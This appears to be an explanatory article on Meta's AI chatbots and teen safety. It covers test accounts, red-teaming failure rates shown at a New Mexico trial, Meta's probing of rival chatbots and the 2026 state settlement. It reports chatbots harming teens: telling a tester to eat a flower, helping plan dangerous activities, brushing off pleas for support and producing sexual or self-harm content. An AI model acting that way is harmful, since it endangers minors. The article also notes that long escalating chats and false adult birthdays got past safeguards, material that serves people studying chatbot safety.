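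Meta also doesn't appear to have published its revised guidelines. Markey and Hawley had both asked for them, and Meta may have given either senator a copy in private. The closest thing parents have is a statement on the same help page that the assistant will not engage with teens on suicide, eating disorders, or romantic or sexual conversations. This is firmer than "potentially inappropriate", and because it is a public promise to parents, an attorney general could cite it in a deception case if the assistant behaved otherwise. But parents can't learn from it how Meta's contractors should grade a borderline reply. The help page also lists "romantic writing" among the topics a teen might raise, and only the guidelines would show how far the assistant may go when a 15-year-old asks it for a love letter addressed to her.

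## What tests, court records and the 2026 settlement show

Meta's promises cover what its chatbots say to teens in private, and parents see only a list of topics. Better evidence comes from people who pose as teens and save the replies, and from Meta's own test results, some of which became public at a trial in New Mexico.

### Tests with teen accounts

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, assessed Meta AI in August 2025 using teen test accounts. It found that the chatbot repeatedly gave advice that could cause serious injury or death. In one exchange, a tester said a flower looked delicious and asked whether to eat it, and Meta AI agreed. The assessment also found that the chatbot helped plan dangerous activities but dismissed genuine requests for support. James Steyer, who runs the organisation, said the system needed to be "completely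 rebuilt" and that Meta AI was unsuitable for anyone under 18.

The examples don't fully support Steyer's verdict on the whole product, because the assessors were looking for failures. But a teenager in crisis may need help only once, and the assessors found that Meta AI performed worst in crisis conversations.

The flower example also shows a gap in Meta's later promises, which are mostly bans on particular subjects. None of the bans covers questions about plants, so a chatbot could follow every ban and still tell a child to eat something poisonous.

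Meta announced its retraining at the end of the same month, so these results describe the chatbots it was trying to fix. To find out whether the retraining worked, testers would have to repeat the tests with the same prompts and count the failures. They would need to try long conversations as well as single questions, because the Wall Street Journal's testers had obtained sexual material by letting conversations escalate. They would also need some accounts with false adult birthdays, since Meta's restrictions apply only to users it recognises as teens.

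### Meta's own results in the New Mexico trial

In early 2026 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, took Meta to trial over design choices that he said had failed to protect children from predators. Lawyers showed the court an internal Meta report, dated 6 June 2025, with results from red teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail so that the company can fix it.

Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a summary of reporting by Axios, gives the chatbots' failure rates in testing as 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for sexual, violent or hateful content, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified about the results, said the chatbots had broken Meta's own content policies almost two-thirds of the time. He told the court he would not want a user under 18 exposed to some of those conversations.

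These red-teaming rates are compatible with Meta's April figure of 0.02% for sexual content. They describe how the chatbots responded when testers tried to elicit prohibited content, whereas Meta's figure covered everything its chatbots said to minors in a month. A parent would want to know both, but Meta published only the more favorable figure.

After Axios reported the testimony, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone wrote on X that the tests had raised concerns and so "we did not launch this product". He said Meta tested products to find such faults. McCoy had testified that the document showed "outcomes of the product when it was deployed".

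Stone and McCoy can't both be right about the same product. AI Studio had been open to the American public for eleven months by the date of the report, so Meta can't have held it back. Stone may have meant a newer version, or a feature that Meta dropped after seeing the results. If so, Meta deserves some credit for looking for problems before a launch and acting on what it found. If McCoy is right, Meta knew in June that characters already available to teens failed most of these tests, but did not announce limits on them until late August or suspend them until January. The name and version number of the tested product would settle the dispute.

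The report's timing is awkward for Meta. The report came out four days before Meta's 10 June deadline to answer the 28 attorneys general who had asked about role-play with minors.

McCoy also said that companies should red-team a product before releasing it to the public, particularly when minors will use it. The Molly Rose Foundation had made the same complaint about Meta the previous August.

### Meta's tests of rival chatbots

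Meta also tested competitors' chatbots. According to WIRED's reporting, as summarised by The Decoder, hundreds of contractors set up accounts with birth dates that made them appear under 18. They asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI about sensitive subjects, including self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. The project, which Meta called "Cannes", ran through the contractor Covalen until at least April 2026. A single round in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* describes one prompt written in the voice of a 13-year-old who was pregnant by an adult neighbour.

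Meta called this "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it had not trained its own models on the replies. The three companies whose chatbots were tested had not agreed to it. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that their terms of service forbid such testing and that Character.AI complained of a violation. Some contractors feared they might be generating or preserving abuse material.

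Meta's defence is reasonable up to a point, because testers have to imitate a distressed child to learn how a chatbot treats one. The defence also means that Meta had the staff and the method to run tens of thousands of teen prompts in the month it announced its retraining. It could have run the same prompts through its own chatbots before and after the retraining and published both sets of results.

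### Federal and state inquiries

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Meta and several other chatbot companies to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teens. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can lead only to a public report, but the FTC can also bring a case based on what it learns.

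In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general asked for safety testing and recall procedures. Bonifield's *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI* reports that they also warned that chatbots could be violating state laws and called AI "a danger to the public". This was closer to a legal accusation than the August letter had been. Most of the companies made no public statement at first. In November, 36 attorneys general had also defended their right to act by urging Congress not to override state AI laws through a defence bill.

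Texas began investigating AI Studio in August 2025 and signed its own agreement with Meta, worth more than $1 billion, a year later. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) says the Texas and multistate agreements together require many changes to Facebook and Instagram. It is unclear whether the Texas agreement ends the AI Studio investigation.

### The settlement of August 2026

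The states' long-running case over Facebook and Instagram reached a jury on 18 August 2026, in a federal court in Oakland, California. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, in a trial meant to indicate how the other states' claims might fare. The trial was expected to run through October (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), but Meta settled on 26 August.

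Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories under the main agreement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives a total of roughly $18 billion, including the separate agreement with Texas. Florida and New Mexico are the only states in neither agreement.

According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the payments run over ten years and the main terms for users under 18 are:

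- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default overnight or during school hours
- no display of like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- a way to report harmful content, with Meta answering 90% of reports within six hours

If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. Meta must also improve how it detects users under 18, listen to an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general, and stop making misleading statements about its safety features.

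The agreement needed court approval. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered final judgment on the federal part the same day, and Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) confirms the date. MLex counts 27 states in that judgment, but its text lists 29. Other states had sued Meta in their own courts, which have to enter separate judgments. It is unclear whether all of those courts have done so.

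### What the settlement means for a character inside Instagram

Section II of the judgment, which sets out how Meta must behave, contains no rule about chatbots. Meta's duties apply to a "Meta SMP", the judgment's term for the Meta social media platforms it covers. The definitions of that term and of "New SMP Entrant", which deals with newcomers, both exclude messaging and products whose primary function is AI or chatbots.

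The settlement therefore doesn't cover the separate Meta AI app, which is only a chatbot, and presumably doesn't cover WhatsApp, which is a messaging service. It does cover Instagram, since people mainly use it for photos and videos. The wording is harder to apply to the chatbots within Instagram.

If Meta brings the characters back for teens and a 15-year-old starts chatting with one in Instagram, the states could argue that the character is a feature of Instagram, like its filters, because she uses it in the same app with the same account. They could add that the AI exclusion depends on a product's primary function, and Instagram's is not chatting with software. Meta could reply that AI characters are a separate product, with their own name and creation tool, offered inside several apps. Their primary function would then plainly be AI.

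Even if the states won that argument, Meta could argue that the definition's exclusion for messaging applies, because she talks to the character by exchanging messages with it. The states would have to persuade a judge that "messaging" means people writing to each other, not a person typing to a machine. Meta's second argument looks more dangerous for the states because it doesn't depend on whether the character counts as a separate product.

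Whatever the result, she could still talk to the assistant in the Meta AI app at one in the morning, and that time would not count towards the settlement's two-hour limit. If the character is part of Instagram, her chats with it count towards that limit and have to stop at midnight. If it isn't, the settlement does not require Meta to apply those restrictions to the chats, though locking the app at midnight would still block them unless Meta kept that part open.

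Neither reading controls what the character says. No chatbot rule in the settlement would forbid it from telling her at four in the afternoon that it loved her. The closest provision is Meta's commitment to maintain, review and improve its existing safety measures for teen content. The states might argue that those measures include the August 2025 retraining and the 13+ standard that Meta later applied to its AI. Meta would probably answer that the commitment is about posts and videos, and the settlement's definitions would help its case.

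The ban on misleading statements could be more useful. If Meta's assurance to parents about romantic conversations turned out to be false, a state could ask the court to treat it as a misleading statement about a safety feature. The court would have to accept that a chatbot's safeguards are part of the platforms the judgment covers. This would be quicker than a new consumer protection case, because the court would only have to decide whether Meta had broken an existing order.

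Of the settlement's terms, better age checks may help teen chatbot users most, even though they weren't written for chatbots. A 14-year-old who has claimed to be 19 gets the adult chatbot. She should get the teen version if the settlement makes Meta identify her as a teen on Instagram and Meta uses the same age estimate for its AI, as it said it would when it paused the AI characters.

### Which claims the states kept

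In exchange for the money and the new rules, the states gave up some of their right to sue. Section IV of the judgment limits this release to the conduct alleged in their suits. California's 2023 suit was about features that drive compulsive use, data collected from children under 13, and false assurances about the safety of Facebook and Instagram. Meta launched its first AI characters only that autumn, and the guidelines on romance became public two years later. A claim about what a chatbot said to a teenager in 2025 therefore seems to fall outside the release.

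Meta's best reply would rest on the false assurances. It could argue that the states had already accused it of misleading parents about Instagram's safety in general, and that a complaint about misleading them over Instagram's chatbots repeats that accusation with a new example. This argument would be hard to apply to the chatbots' conduct but more plausible for Meta's advertising. It would also threaten the deception case, which is otherwise the easiest for a state to bring.

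Section IV also reserves claims arising from investigations named in a Colorado letter of 25 August 2026, the day before the settlement. It is unknown whether that letter names AI chatbots. If it does, the participating states have expressly kept those claims, and Meta would have little basis for arguing otherwise. If it doesn't, the states would have to argue that the release is too narrow to cover chatbots. Meta might respond that the states listed the investigations they wanted to reserve and left chatbots out. But a reservation is needed only for claims that the release would otherwise cover, so the omission would weaken the states' position without defeating it.

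None of this binds New Mexico, which went to trial alone. It won a $942 million judgment against Meta over harms associated with Facebook and Instagram, according to Iceclog's *New Mexico Targets AI and Chatbots After $942 Million Meta Ruling*. It is unclear whether the court's order also restricts Meta's chatbots, although the failure rates in Meta's red-teaming report were part of the evidence. Torrez is working with state lawmakers on two bills on consumer protection and children's safety online, and he expects them to cover AI and chatbots. The bills are only weak evidence that the order leaves chatbots out, because an order against Meta would not bind other companies and Torrez would want a law that does.

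### The attorneys general's plans for chatbots

On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern." Whitford and Miller (2026), who quoted him in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected pressure on chatbot companies to grow. Weiser's comment makes it a little more likely that the Colorado letter of the previous day mentions chatbots, though he was speaking about the industry, not Meta's products.

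Two months later, nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for stronger protections for minors online. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* presents the request as a sign that they thought the settlement was insufficient. They had practical reasons to ask, since the settlement does not restrict Meta's competitors, and some of Meta's own limits tighten only if those competitors agree to similar ones.

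The attorneys general's first large coordinated action over chatbots after the settlement was against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, all of which had just settled with Meta, filed separate suits against the company. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that the suits shared lawyers and long identical passages, and included many of the claims the states had made against Meta.
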